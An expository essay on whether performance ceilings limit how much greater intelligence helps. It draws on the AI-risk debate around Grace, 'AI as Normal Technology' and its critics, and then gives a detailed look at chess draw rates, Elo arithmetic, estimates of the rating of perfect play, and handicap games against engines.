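# Performance ceilings and near-optimal play: how much greater intelligence can buy

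## The claim that many tasks have a ceiling

A performance ceiling is the best result that any agent could achieve on a task, given its rules and the available information and resources. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence, people who predict what a far more intelligent system could do usually assume that there is ample headroom. Some tasks have none, and a number of writers suspect that such tasks are common, and that greater intelligence would therefore improve results less than the size of the increase suggests.

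Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is the standard example of a task with a ceiling. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, so a computer can check every line of play and confirm that neither side can force a win. An attentive child soon learns never to lose and never to miss a win when a careless opponent allows one. This is perfect play, meaning that it never turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. A vastly more intelligent machine would draw every game against that child.

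The argument extends this from the child to skilled people in general:

1. Every task has a best achievable result.
2. On many tasks, skilled humans already come near it.
3. On those tasks, extra intelligence adds little.
4. The tasks that decide who holds power are mostly of this kind.
5. So a large gap in intelligence between AI and humans need not produce a large gap in power.

Step 1 is nearly true by definition, and step 3 follows from step 2 as long as only the quality of the result counts. Steps 2 and 4 are empirical. Settling them requires measuring how far the best forecasters, generals or engineers fall short of what is possible, and finding out which of their tasks power depends on. Noughts and crosses satisfies step 2 but is no evidence for step 4, because being good at it doesn't bring power. Step 5 also assumes that small advantages stay small. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an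 essay on the limits that computation sets to machines, disputes this, arguing that a slight lead on single tasks can have large consequences for the agent that holds it, and that these consequences can compound.

### Where headroom is small and where it is large

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) lists gaps she sees in the case that AI endangers human survival. One is that some tasks seem to leave little room for improvement, and she names three kinds. The first is tasks with a known best result that people can nearly match. Machines cannot win at noughts and crosses more often than the best humans, for example, or solve Rubik's cubes much more reliably, and she says the same of getting calories out of fuel. The second is tasks where humans already get most of the value. She supposes that forks are already 95 per cent as good as they can be, so a machine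 might improve them more than twice as fast as humans do but could never make one twice as good. The third is tasks where better performance quickly becomes intractable, either because the computation required grows too large or because the system is chaotic. She thinks AI probably cannot predict the weather much further ahead than people can, for example.

Against these she sets four kinds of task where a lot of headroom seems likely:

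- Competitive tasks, where the value of a performance depends on whether it beats the opponent's, so that improvement goes on paying as long as the opponent keeps improving too.
- Tasks where doing the same thing twice as fast is twice as good, and where thinking time sets the speed.
- Tasks where there is reason to believe that the best possible performance is radically better than any yet seen. One might work out from theory how high chess ratings must go before play is perfect; perhaps very high, she writes, adding that she does not know.
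- Tasks where humans use very inefficient methods. People hold only a few digits in their heads, so the success of calculators was perhaps foreseeable. She suspects that she herself thinks about macroeconomics with intuitions made for water.

Grace acknowledges that competitive tasks complicate the claim. In a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an AI may well beat every human, but the total available to win stays the same. If prosecutors and defence lawyers are both superb, for example, verdicts come out much as they did before. This reassures people who care about the total but not the losing side, and power depends largely on who loses.

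She guesses that there is "a lot" of headroom in the domains that will matter, "but it isn't obvious." She offers examples rather than measurements and calls the matter an open question. She also says that the human to compare with an AI may be one with technology at hand, a qualification on which later disputes depend.

### Four kinds of ceiling

Grace's class of intractable tasks groups chance with hard computation. The two behave differently enough that they should be treated separately, which gives four kinds of ceiling.

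The simplest kind of ceiling is a capped outcome, where the rules limit how good a result can be. Examples are a draw against an opponent who makes no losing mistakes and a solved Rubik's Cube. More information or computing power cannot raise the limit.

Chance sets a ceiling of another sort. Suppose that an event will happen with probability p, given everything anyone could know beforehand, and that a forecaster announces the probability q. Score the forecast by the squared difference between q and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average penalty is then

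p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, which remains even when the forecaster uses the available information as well as possible. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when q equals p. If p is 0.6, a flawless forecaster has an average penalty of 0.24, and one who says 0.7 has a penalty of 0.25. With the same information, greater intelligence could therefore reduce the second forecaster's penalty by only 0.01. New information can lower the first term, since a good poll on average moves p towards 0 or 1, but such information gets harder to obtain. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports the argument that many predictions require exponentially more measurements as the horizon lengthens.

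A task can also have a ceiling because existing solutions already provide most of the possible value, as with the fork. If the present design delivers 95 per cent of that value, no successor can be worth more than about 5 per cent extra. This limit comes from what people want a fork for, not from the rules of a game, so somebody who invents a different way of eating escapes it.

The last case is intractable computation, where a best answer exists but finding it takes more work than anyone can do. The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In the worst case, the work required by known exact methods grows very rapidly as cities are added. The writer Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, applied the idea to AI design. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence,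 an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 per cent of the AI's own intelligence.

The essay's objections show how a theorem about computation can be true and still be a poor guide to who wins. Worst cases are rare in practice, and near-optimal answers often take little computation. By 2007, for example, there was a tour of 1,904,711 cities whose length was within 0.0474 per cent of the optimum. Two agents can face the same growth curve and still differ in speed by orders of magnitude, because the theory leaves out hardware and the quality of the code. Naam's calculation assumes fixed resources, but a capable agent can acquire more. It can also change the problem, as when white lines painted on a warehouse floor allow a robot that steers worse than a human worker to do well enough.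 This last objection also applies outside computation, because a ceiling holds only for given rules, information and resources, and an intelligent agent may work to change them.

### Quality, speed and cost

All four kinds limit how good a single result can be, but not how fast or how cheaply an agent can produce it. The noughts-and-crosses machine plays no better than the child, but it can play a million games in the time the child takes to play one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose terms Sotala sets out, distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: a speed superintelligence thinks faster than humans, a collective one consists of many smaller intellects, and a quality one is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A ceiling on quality would leave a quality superintelligence with little advantage, but the other two kinds might still gain a great deal.

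The value of speed depends on what causes the delay. Grace imagines that if headroom is small, there will be a brief golden age of science in which progress is very fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck. Medicine would not benefit in this way because its trials are slow. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas because few jobs need rapid calculation or quick reactions, and people build narrow automatic tools for those that do, such as controlling nuclear reactors. Their argument addresses reaction time but is weaker when applied to volume of output. A system that drafts a month's worth of ordinary contracts in an hour gives its owner an advantage even if no single contract is better than a good lawyer's.

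### The irreducible-error claim and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the ceiling argument its best-known recent form in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that machines far surpass people at chess, but expect this to happen on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many other areas, including some prominent in hopes and fears about AI, they think that irreducible error is high and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". In slides of the same name, Narayanan argues that most tasks are unlike chess. He sorts the limits on human ability into computational ones, as in chess, intrinsic ones, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research.

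"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the claim testable. It predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". It makes the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The condition about self-interest matters because many experiments ask people only to change an opinion, which requires no sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that "meaningfully" is imprecise, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

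The longest reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written by the blogger Scott Alexander and others from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It grants that irreducible error exists but sees no reason to place it at the human level, and doubts that there is such a level. It argues that talent has a long tail, so the best person in a city of a million outperforms the best in a village of a hundred, and better tools raise the record further. An observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the limit of forecasting. In 2010, the observer would have chosen individual "superforecasters", the small group whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock found to be exceptionally accurate, and in 2020, teams of them. The paper adds that evolution on the savannah did not select for accuracy in forecasting contests. Sotala had earlier made the underlying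 logical point that limits to prediction do not imply that humans are close to them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* does concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the room for improvement there may be small.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they had never meant the ceiling was a permanently fixed number. Better polls and better training improve forecasts, and AI may help with the training. They argued that forecasting has a fairly simple computational structure, so expert teams with modest tools can extract nearly all the information in the data, and a huge advantage in calculation adds almost nothing.

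This clears up a misunderstanding, but it also changes step 2. If "human performance" includes what people can do with whatever AI tools they have, it can keep rising, so it isn't already at a fixed ceiling. The remaining claim is about the difference between an AI alone and people who work with AI. That difference could be zero even if people with the tools far outperform people without them. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the claim is true by construction, since any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the human who uses it. The post gives protein structure and theorem proving as counterexamples, and regards neither as a contest of speed. By its figures, humans had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins before the program AlphaFold reached about 90, so it was easy to mistake the human limit for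 the limit of the task.

AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) raises a different objection. It accepts the ceiling on forecasting but denies that this proves much. It compares most predictions to predicting next month's weather, and predicts that AI will become only slightly better at them than the best human. But it argues that forecasting is the exception, and that chess, mathematics and programming are the rule. It compares resting the general case on forecasting to dismissing superintelligence because no machine can beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. It disputes the word "many" in step 2 because it predicts that AI will eventually far surpass the best humans at most tasks.

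Early tests do not settle the prediction about forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) puts the best models about level with elite humans, while *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that top human forecasters were still ahead of individual bots as of May. Parity would fit either view. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) frames the deciding question as whether the models now level off or keep improving.

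The dispute also affects the claim that AI could be to humans what humans are to apes. If steps 2 and 4 are true, the comparison is misleading even for an AI as far ahead of humans in intelligence as humans are ahead of apes, because humans have little room left to improve in the skills that bring power, whereas apes had an enormous amount. If either step is false, the ceiling argument gives no reason to reject the comparison.

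### What an Elo rating measures

Games supply the cleanest measurements of headroom, and the usual unit is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength. The difference between two ratings predicts the average score between the players, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, which amounts to about 76 points from a hundred games. The formula gives the same score whether those points come from 76 wins and 24 losses or from 52 wins and 48 draws.

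A rating difference predicts a score, but it is easy to misread as an amount of value. A 200-point lead predicts a score of 76 per cent whatever the stakes. Ratings are also relative, so if everybody gains 200 points, nobody's expected score changes. A cap on outcomes compresses rating differences. For example, a slightly careless noughts-and-crosses player who draws nine games in ten with a perfect opponent and loses the tenth scores 45 per cent, which puts the perfect player only 35 points above him.

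Even where ratings can keep rising, each further gain adds less to the expected score against a given opponent. The first 200 points of rating advantage raise the expected score by 26 percentage points, the next 200 by 15 and the next 200 by 6. At a lead of 800 points, the stronger player's expected score is already 99 per cent, so a higher rating can add at most one percentage point against that opponent.

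## Chess: draw rates and the rating of perfect play

Chess has two kinds of ceiling, one set by its rules and the other by computation. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that neither side can force a win from the starting position. If they are right, a flawless defender can hold any opponent to a draw. Settling the question by computation is far beyond any existing machine. Grandmasters draw most of their games with each other, but that doesn't show that they already play about as well as anyone could.

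### How often strong players draw

In August 2026 ten grandmasters rated between 2701 and 2792 played 45 classical (slow) games at the Sinquefield Cup, one of the year's strongest tournaments. The crosstable in the Grand Chess Tour's *2026 Sinquefield Cup* (2026) shows that 29 of them, or 64 per cent, were draws. Dommaraju Gukesh and Javokhir Sindarov drew the first four games of the world championship match that began in Geneva that November, according to *Gukesh vs Sindarov* (2026). In 2018 Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve classical games of their title match, which *Is Classical Chess Dead From Draws* (SmarterChess, 2018) describes as a first in the championship's history. The draw rate is lower over a longer period, at 53 per cent of the 78,468 games since 1970 that ChessBase (2017) counted between players rated above 2600, but that sample mixes slow games with fast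 ones, which may produce more wins.

Human draw rates also depend on money and rules. FIDE's *Wesley So claims his third Sinquefield Cup title* (2026) reports that the Sinquefield Cup organisers set aside $125,000 for players who won games. ETV Bharat's *World Chess Championship* (2026) reports that the 2026 championship match pays $200,000 for each win and forbids the players to agree a draw before move 40. Players can still draw earlier by repeating the position, as Gukesh and Sindarov did in the first and fourth games, after 38 and 34 moves. A draw rate therefore reflects how much risk players wanted to take as well as how well they played.

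Engines, the programs that play chess, have no prize money to protect, but their draw rates depend heavily on the openings that organisers give them. The main contest is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which ends each season with a 100-game "superfinal" between the two best engines. The open-source engine Stockfish has won the last twelve seasons. These are some of its superfinals, from the list in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*:

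| Season | Ended | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses | Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | April 2018 | Houdini | 20 | 78 | 2 | 59 |
| 14 | February 2019 | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 | 50.5 |
| 16 | October 2019 | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 | 54.5 |
| 21 | August 2021 | Leela Chess Zero | 19 | 74 | 7 | 56 |
| 25 | October 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52 |
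| 27 | January 2025 | Leela Chess Zero | 35 | 47 | 18 | 58.5 |
| 28 | September 2025 | Leela Chess Zero | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5 |
| 29 | April 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59 |

Between 2016 and 2021, eight of the ten superfinals that Stockfish won had between 73 and 81 draws. By 2026 the number had fallen to 36, even though the engines had become stronger. This is most likely because the organisers moved to more lopsided openings. TCEC dictates the first moves of each game, and *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (My TCEC Experience blog, 2025) notes that the engines had almost no freedom to choose the opening. To keep the contest fair, each engine plays every opening once as White and once as Black.

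An opening that nearly wins for one side produces decisive games without showing which engine is better. Games 97 and 98 of the Season 28 superfinal started from the same line of the French Defence, and White won both, so the pair was level. My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Leela won 21 games in that match but came out ahead in only five of the 50 pairs, so Stockfish won the return game from the same opening in the other sixteen cases. Draws can be more common in a league of more varied strength than in the final. The draw rate in the premier division that season was 59.4 per cent, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 premier division statistics* (2025).

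Correspondence chess removes the opening restriction and adds human guidance. Players have days for each move and may consult engines, so one side wins only if the other makes a mistake that both the player and the software miss. Draws are so common that organisers have begun to change the scoring. In November 2025, readers discussing ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* described a system that splits four points 3–1 if a drawn game ends with one side ahead in material, and 2–2 if material is level or the game ends before move 31. Grandmaster Karsten Müller expected this system to produce fewer 2–2 results than top-level correspondence chess usually does.

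### Why stronger players draw more

If the starting position is a draw, a player can win only after the opponent makes a losing mistake, so players who make fewer such mistakes draw more often. Suppose that each player makes a losing mistake in a fraction m of games and that the opponent always punishes it. The probability of a draw is then (1 − m)². Two players who each err in 30 per cent of their games draw 49 per cent of the time, and two who each err in 10 per cent draw 81 per cent of the time.

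The reverse inference fails because opponents do not always punish mistakes. A grandmaster may allow a win that takes fifteen exact moves to prove, and the opponent may miss it. The game is then drawn, although both have played badly by the standard of a perfect player. Small inaccuracies can also cancel out, since a drawn position usually remains drawn after one or two of them. H. G. Muller argued on the computer-chess forum TalkChess that even a draw rate of 100 per cent would show only that the difference between the players' imperfections was too small to push either of them out of the drawing zone.

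Checking the best humans' moves with an engine gives an estimate of how much they give away. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, did this for world championship games since the nineteenth century. For each move, he compared the engine's expected result after its own first choice with its expected result after the move actually played, then added up the losses over the game. A total of 1 is equivalent to giving away one whole game. Carlsen lost an average of 0.41 points per game over 56 title games, Viswanathan Anand 0.40 over 88, and Garry Kasparov 0.52 over 197. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official champion, lost 1.30. In a larger set of elite games, played both in and outside title matches, Carlsen's average was 0.66.

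Champions have become much more accurate since Steinitz, but they still lose about 0.4 points per game through errors, where a win is worth one point. This figure compares their play with an engine's rather than with perfect play. When Ismail applied the method to top engines, several had negative losses because the engines judging them were weaker. The human champions' true shortfall could be larger or smaller than 0.4, depending on how often the judging engine was wrong.

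Engines surpassed the strongest humans nearly three decades ago and now beat grandmasters even when the engine starts with less material. Two grandmasters who draw 64 per cent of their games with each other would both lose repeatedly to Stockfish, so their draws show that they are well matched rather than that they play almost perfectly.

### How draws compress ratings

Draws shrink a lead in chess as they do in noughts and crosses: a player who wins one game in ten and draws the rest scores 55 per cent, which is worth only 35 points. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating difference for any score s:

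d = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A weekend player rated 35 points above a clubmate would hardly notice the difference, but an engine that never loses to its rival has shown a substantial advantage.

Two rows of the table illustrate the effect. Stockfish scored 59 out of 100 in both Season 11 and Season 29, so the formula gives a lead of about 63 points in both cases. But in 2018 it won 20 games and lost 2, and in 2026 it won 41 and lost 23. If one discards the draws and applies the formula to the decisive games alone, the first lead becomes 400 points and the second about 100. (Some of the decisive games in 2026 owed more to the opening than to either engine, which lowers the second figure further.)

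Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws*, proposed treating a draw as an unfinished game that the players must replay. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the engine Komodo, replied that this scale was already called WILO, for "wins and losses only", and that one advantage was that rating gains do not shrink when the engines have more time to think. Ed Schröder then published a list calculated this way, in which Stockfish 13 was rated 4098, almost 500 points above Stockfish 10 at 3601.

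So a small Elo gap at the top does not prove that little improvement remains. The stronger engine may make almost no mistakes, while the weaker one makes few enough that most games are still drawn. That difference matters a lot to someone who needs never to lose, but little to someone who needs to score points against a strong opponent.

### Estimates of a perfect player's rating

The room for improvement over the best human player is the rating of perfect play, which is unknown, minus that player's rating. Published estimates of the rating of perfect play range from about 3,500 to almost 7,000, because each rests on a different assumption about how results change beyond the strongest players tested.

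Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies cheating and skill in chess, defines a strategy as top-class if its expected score is at least 0.25 against every possible opposing strategy (*CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday*, University at Buffalo seminar notes, 2025). An engine that drew half its games against a perfect player and lost the rest would just qualify. Regan thinks it possible, and even plausible, that the best engines are top-class on ordinary hardware with two hours for the game plus 30 seconds per move, provided they vary their play a little at random. Without that variation, an opponent who knew exactly how an engine would reply could steer the game towards a position in which it errs.

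A score of 25 per cent corresponds to a rating deficit of 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points, which Regan rounds to 200. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be more than 200 points above it, which puts the limit in the 3800s. He therefore regards 3500 to 4000 as the reasonable range for perfect play.

The limit depends on the 25 per cent score, which is a judgement, since nobody can play Stockfish against all possible opponents. If Stockfish could score only 10 per cent against the best of them, the limit would be 382 points above its rating, and at 1 per cent it would be about 800 points above.

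Regan also estimated the rating of perfect play from data on human games, with widely varying results. One measure is the share of a player's moves that match the engine's first choice. This share rises roughly in a straight line with rating, and the line reaches 100 per cent above 5000. But leading engines agree with each other on the best move only about 75 per cent of the time at the search depths he uses, so a perfect player need not match any one of them every time. The line reaches 75 per cent at a rating within his range.

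Regan's other measure is the average amount by which a player's moves worsen the position, scaled for how one-sided the position already is. A straight line fitted to games from the second half of 2024 reaches zero error at a rating of 3193, which is too low to be the rating of perfect play because existing engines are rated higher. A curve fitted to games from January 2025 gives about 3500. Data from a weekly online blitz tournament give more than 4600, which he thinks may correspond to about 3800 after adjusting for the lower quality of fast play and the website's higher ratings.

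He warns against reading much into any of these figures. The engine that analysed the games ran with limited time and depth, at a strength of about 3100 to 3200. Beyond roughly 3100 it cannot reliably distinguish a player's mistakes from its own, so any estimate above that level needs other evidence. The measurements can separate humans from computers in most cases, but they cannot establish the rating of perfect play.

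#### Extending the draw rate

Another method uses the tendency of stronger engines to draw more often. In the TalkChess thread *Perfect play*, Karlsson suggested plotting engines' draw rates against their ratings and extending the curve until every game is a draw. One participant did so with results from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer project that tests engines against each other. He used only games between engines rated within 20 points of each other, and a straight line through the draw rates reached 100 per cent at a rating of about 4400. Kai Laskos had obtained a similar figure, 4450, by adding up the shrinking benefit of each doubling of an engine's thinking time. He thought a perfect engine's rating would be between 3800 and 5000.

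In the Lichess thread *is there a maximum theoretical elo*, a line through both human and engine results gives a higher figure, reaching 100 per cent draws at about 5200. The first contributor offered this as a lower bound, because he expected the curve to flatten near the top and the engines of the time were too weak to show where.

Both figures assume that the line stays straight and that a draw rate of 100 per cent means perfect play. Muller's objection applies to the second assumption, since two equally flawed engines could draw every game while playing well below perfection, and the line would then reach 100 per cent too early. Norm Pollock pointed out a different source of error in the same thread. Programs that share code tend to evaluate positions similarly, so they draw more often than their strength alone would explain.

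In the TCEC superfinals of the past five years, draws became rarer as Stockfish improved, and a line fitted to those results would never reach 100 per cent draws. The draw rate depends on the openings as well as the players, so extrapolating it works only if the openings stay the same.

#### Extending the search depth

The highest of the well-known figures comes from search depth, the number of moves that an engine looks ahead. One move by one side is a ply. In 2013 a researcher named Ferreira had the engine Houdini play 24,000 games against itself at depths from 6 to 20 plies. He estimated its strength at depth 20 as 2894 by comparison with grandmasters, and found that each extra ply was worth 66.3 points. If a typical game lasts 40 moves by each side, an engine that searched 80 plies could see to the end of it, which gives

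2894 + (80 − 20) × 66.3 = 6,872

This calculation extrapolates a trend measured over 14 plies to another 60. It assumes that the eightieth ply adds as much strength as the twentieth, whereas Laskos found diminishing returns from extra search. The result also depends heavily on the length of the game. Games between computers average about 64 moves, or 128 plies, and at that length the same formula gives a rating of more than 10,000.

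Arithmetic alone gives a rough upper limit on the rating of perfect play. A player who chooses at random among three sensible moves in each position, only one of which preserves the draw, would draw a 40-move game against a perfect opponent with probability (1/3)⁴⁰. That corresponds to a rating gap of about 7,750 points. Carlsen, whose peak rating was 2882, is certainly better than this player, so perfect play cannot be rated much above 10,600. The limit is safe only because its assumptions are so unfavourable to the random player.

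The disagreement is easier to judge when the Elo formula converts each estimate of a perfect player's rating into an expected score for Stockfish, assuming that Stockfish is rated about 3650 and that all the estimates are on the same scale. If a perfect player were rated 3850, Stockfish would score about a quarter of the points against it. At 4400, Stockfish would score 1.3 per cent, or about one draw in 38 games. At 5200 it would draw about one game in 3,750, and at 6872 fewer than one in 50 million. Anyone who accepts the last figure has to believe that engines that draw most of their games against each other from moderate openings would almost never draw against a perfect player.

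Estimates of the ceiling don't share a common scale, because ratings depend on who is in the pool. When Graham Laight suggested a ceiling near 3,700 in the TalkChess thread *Chess is a Draw* (2024), Uri Blass replied that even current ratings differed between the CCRL lists. The top program on the fast list was rated above 3800 and the top program on the slow list below 3650, though the two were closely related and he saw no reason to think the first was much stronger. Unreliable engines also narrow the range of ratings on a list, because they occasionally beat strong opponents and lose to weak ones. An estimate of 4400 on one list may therefore conflict less with an estimate of 3850 on another than the numbers suggest.

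### Which perfect player?

The definition of perfect play doesn't specify which move a perfect player chooses when several preserve the draw. Presumably most sensible first moves preserve it, as do many weak ones.

One kind of perfect player picks at random among the moves that preserve the best achievable result. It is as likely to begin by pushing a rook's pawn one square as by taking the centre, and it drifts into cramped positions where only one or two moves avoid defeat. It always finds those moves, so it never loses, but it puts no pressure on its opponent. Blass argued that such a player would usually draw with Stockfish because it would not choose the moves that make Stockfish go wrong. If it drew 98 games out of 100 with grandmasters and won the other two, it would score 51 per cent, which would put its rating only 7 points above theirs. Stockfish, though imperfect, would have a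 far higher rating because it beats grandmasters almost every time.

The other version also keeps every draw, but chooses the drawing move that causes the opponent the most trouble. In principle, one could build it by having Stockfish choose among the moves that a complete database of chess marked as safe. It would win many more games than the random version, although both are perfect by the definition. A third kind of player makes a move that loses in theory because it knows that this particular opponent will fail to refute it. That player might beat Stockfish more often than any other player does and still lose to a perfect one, and no set of Elo ratings can represent both results.

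Laskos was less worried by this. He thought that even a complete database that made no special effort to trick its opponents, playing engines rated 3200, 3400, 3600 and so on, would get a rating close to the one given by the draw-rate line. Lyudmil Tsvetkov, also in *Perfect play*, doubted that perfect players would draw every game, because stronger engines were also winning more often with White, and he guessed a rating far above 6000. The disagreement is partly about which kind of perfect player is meant and partly about how often today's engines would make mistakes under pressure, which nobody can measure until a stronger opponent exists.

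Human games offer some evidence that setting problems for an opponent is a separate skill from avoiding mistakes. Ismail gives each player a second score, which rewards results as well as accuracy. Bobby Fischer ties Carlsen for first among elite players on this score, although his moves lost more by the engine's evaluation (0.75 points per game against Carlsen's 0.66). Ismail attributes the tie to Fischer's moves provoking more errors from his opponents.

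Positions differ in the same way. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) studied the results of Lichess games that reached any of 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 rates as equal to within a tenth of a pawn. The data covered 16.1 million occurrences of these positions. After he adjusted for the players' ratings, some positions still favoured White and others Black. The typical bias was only about two percentage points of White's score, but largely the same positions showed it when he repeated the measurement with a separate set of accounts. The side with the worse results also spent longer thinking. The study is a preprint, and players who choose a particular line may know it better than their ratings suggest. Still, a player who knew which drawn positions humans find harder could gain from that knowledge without giving up the theoretical draw.

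Regan's definition avoids most of the dispute because it is based on how a given engine would do against every possible opponent, including one designed to exploit it. His limit of 200 points therefore applies to both the troublemaker and the random drawer. But the limit depends on a much bolder assumption, that Stockfish would score 25 per cent against an opponent who knows everything about its program except the random choices it will make.

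### What the draws establish about headroom

Draws show that the outcome of chess has a cap, so greater intelligence improves results only a little once both players are strong. On Regan's assumption, an engine that improved from Stockfish's level to perfection would raise its expected score against Stockfish from 50 per cent to at most 75 per cent. The gain could be much smaller from balanced openings.

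The same improvement would gain even less against humans, but for a different reason. Existing engines already take nearly all the points that any player could take from a human in an ordinary game. A grandmaster rated 2800 has an expected score of 1.7 per cent against a perfect player rated 3500, the bottom of Regan's range, and 0.1 per cent against one at the top. Even Carlsen at his peak was about 600 points below the bottom of the range. These figures are rough because human and engine ratings come from separate pools.

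So chess does not support the ceiling argument's claim that skilled humans are near the best achievable result. Strong players can also easily mistake their own level for the limit. According to Tsvetkov, José Raúl Capablanca, who became world champion in 1921, claimed that chess was solved, and Fischer made the same claim half a century later. Stronger players came after both of them, followed by engines that neither man could have beaten.

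The cap comes from the rules of chess, not the difficulty of the game. Kaufman suggested on TalkChess that every repetition should count as a win for White and every draw under the fifty-move rule (fifty moves without a capture or pawn move) as a win for Black. He could not tell which side would win with perfect play. Under rules like these, two engines that now draw nearly all their games would produce a winner each time, and the score would reflect a difference in skill that the draws had hidden.

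## Chess and Go with a handicap

Engines take nearly all the points from humans in ordinary games, so those games no longer show how large the difference in skill is. To measure it, the stronger side starts without a knight, a rook or a queen, which chess players call giving odds, and the handicap grows until the two sides score about equally. The final handicap shows how much material superior skill can replace.

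It is also evidence of how far the human is from perfect play. A perfect player who started with an extra knight would almost certainly win every game against any opponent, so each half-point that an engine takes from a human with that advantage comes from human mistakes. In a level game, many of the same mistakes would not affect the score, because the game would still be a draw.

### When the extra piece was enough

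In April 2020 Komodo, then the computer world champion, played six games against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, starting each without one of its knights. Each player had 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds a move. Smerdon's *Knight Slays Dragon* put the engine's rating lead at 900 points, which predicts a score of 99.5 per cent in games without a handicap. In a survey before the match, three-quarters of respondents expected the engine to win easily. Smerdon lost the first game after giving the knight back in the opening, then won the other five.

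Smerdon won by simplifying the position at every opportunity instead of looking for the strongest moves. He exchanged queens early, even when it meant losing a pawn, and chose blocked openings that left Komodo few tactical chances. Doggers quotes Kaufman's conclusion that a full knight was too much to give a grandmaster at that speed (*Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*).

With a large enough handicap, even a weak player can beat a strong chess engine. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal, whose rating was an estimated 1100 or so, played Stockfish 14 at various odds. A player with that rating would have less than one chance in a million of winning a level game. With an extra queen, titotal lost one game in ten. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, they split four games evenly. Winning was much harder when Stockfish was missing only a rook.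 Titotal lost about 20 of those games before getting a draw, and played about 30 more before winning one.

The method was again to exchange pieces. By the traditional count (pawn 1, knight or bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30 per cent. Once the bishops and knights are gone, the count is 27 against 18, an advantage of 50 per cent. An extra rook helps less at first because it sits in the corner until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back much of the difference.

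The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting a superintelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, where the amateur should expect to lose whatever the plan. According to titotal, the amateur only needs an extra queen, and some imbalance of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome. But titotal concedes that chess cannot show how large that imbalance would have to be in a real conflict, where secrecy, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side.

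### Playing for the opponent's mistakes

Stockfish's programmers had never tried to make it good at playing a queen down. An ordinary engine chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply with the best ones, so in a lost position it rates every move as losing. Kaufman (2025) explained in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that deeper search only confirms that the position is hopeless, so the engine picks the move that would hold out longest against another engine. A human may find that move easy to answer.

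Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, compared two moves in a lost position. One gave up a rook, and the other allowed a forced checkmate that began with a sacrifice. Both moves lose against perfect play, and the second loses faster. Kaufman still preferred the second, because even a grandmaster might miss the sacrifice, and a 1 per cent chance of saving the game is better than a 0.001 per cent chance.

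Since 2024 a group of volunteers has built bots that play this way. They started from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the ideas behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, and Kaufman runs the bots on his home computers. The first version used Leela's regular neural network, with a setting that accounted for weaker play from its opponent. In March 2024 it lost 7–3 at knight odds to the grandmaster David Navara. By December the volunteers had trained a network specifically for odds games, and it beat Awonder Liang, who was rated almost the same as Navara, 9.5–4.5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to the new network. In the fastest games of each match, Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 and Liang scored 2 out of 10.

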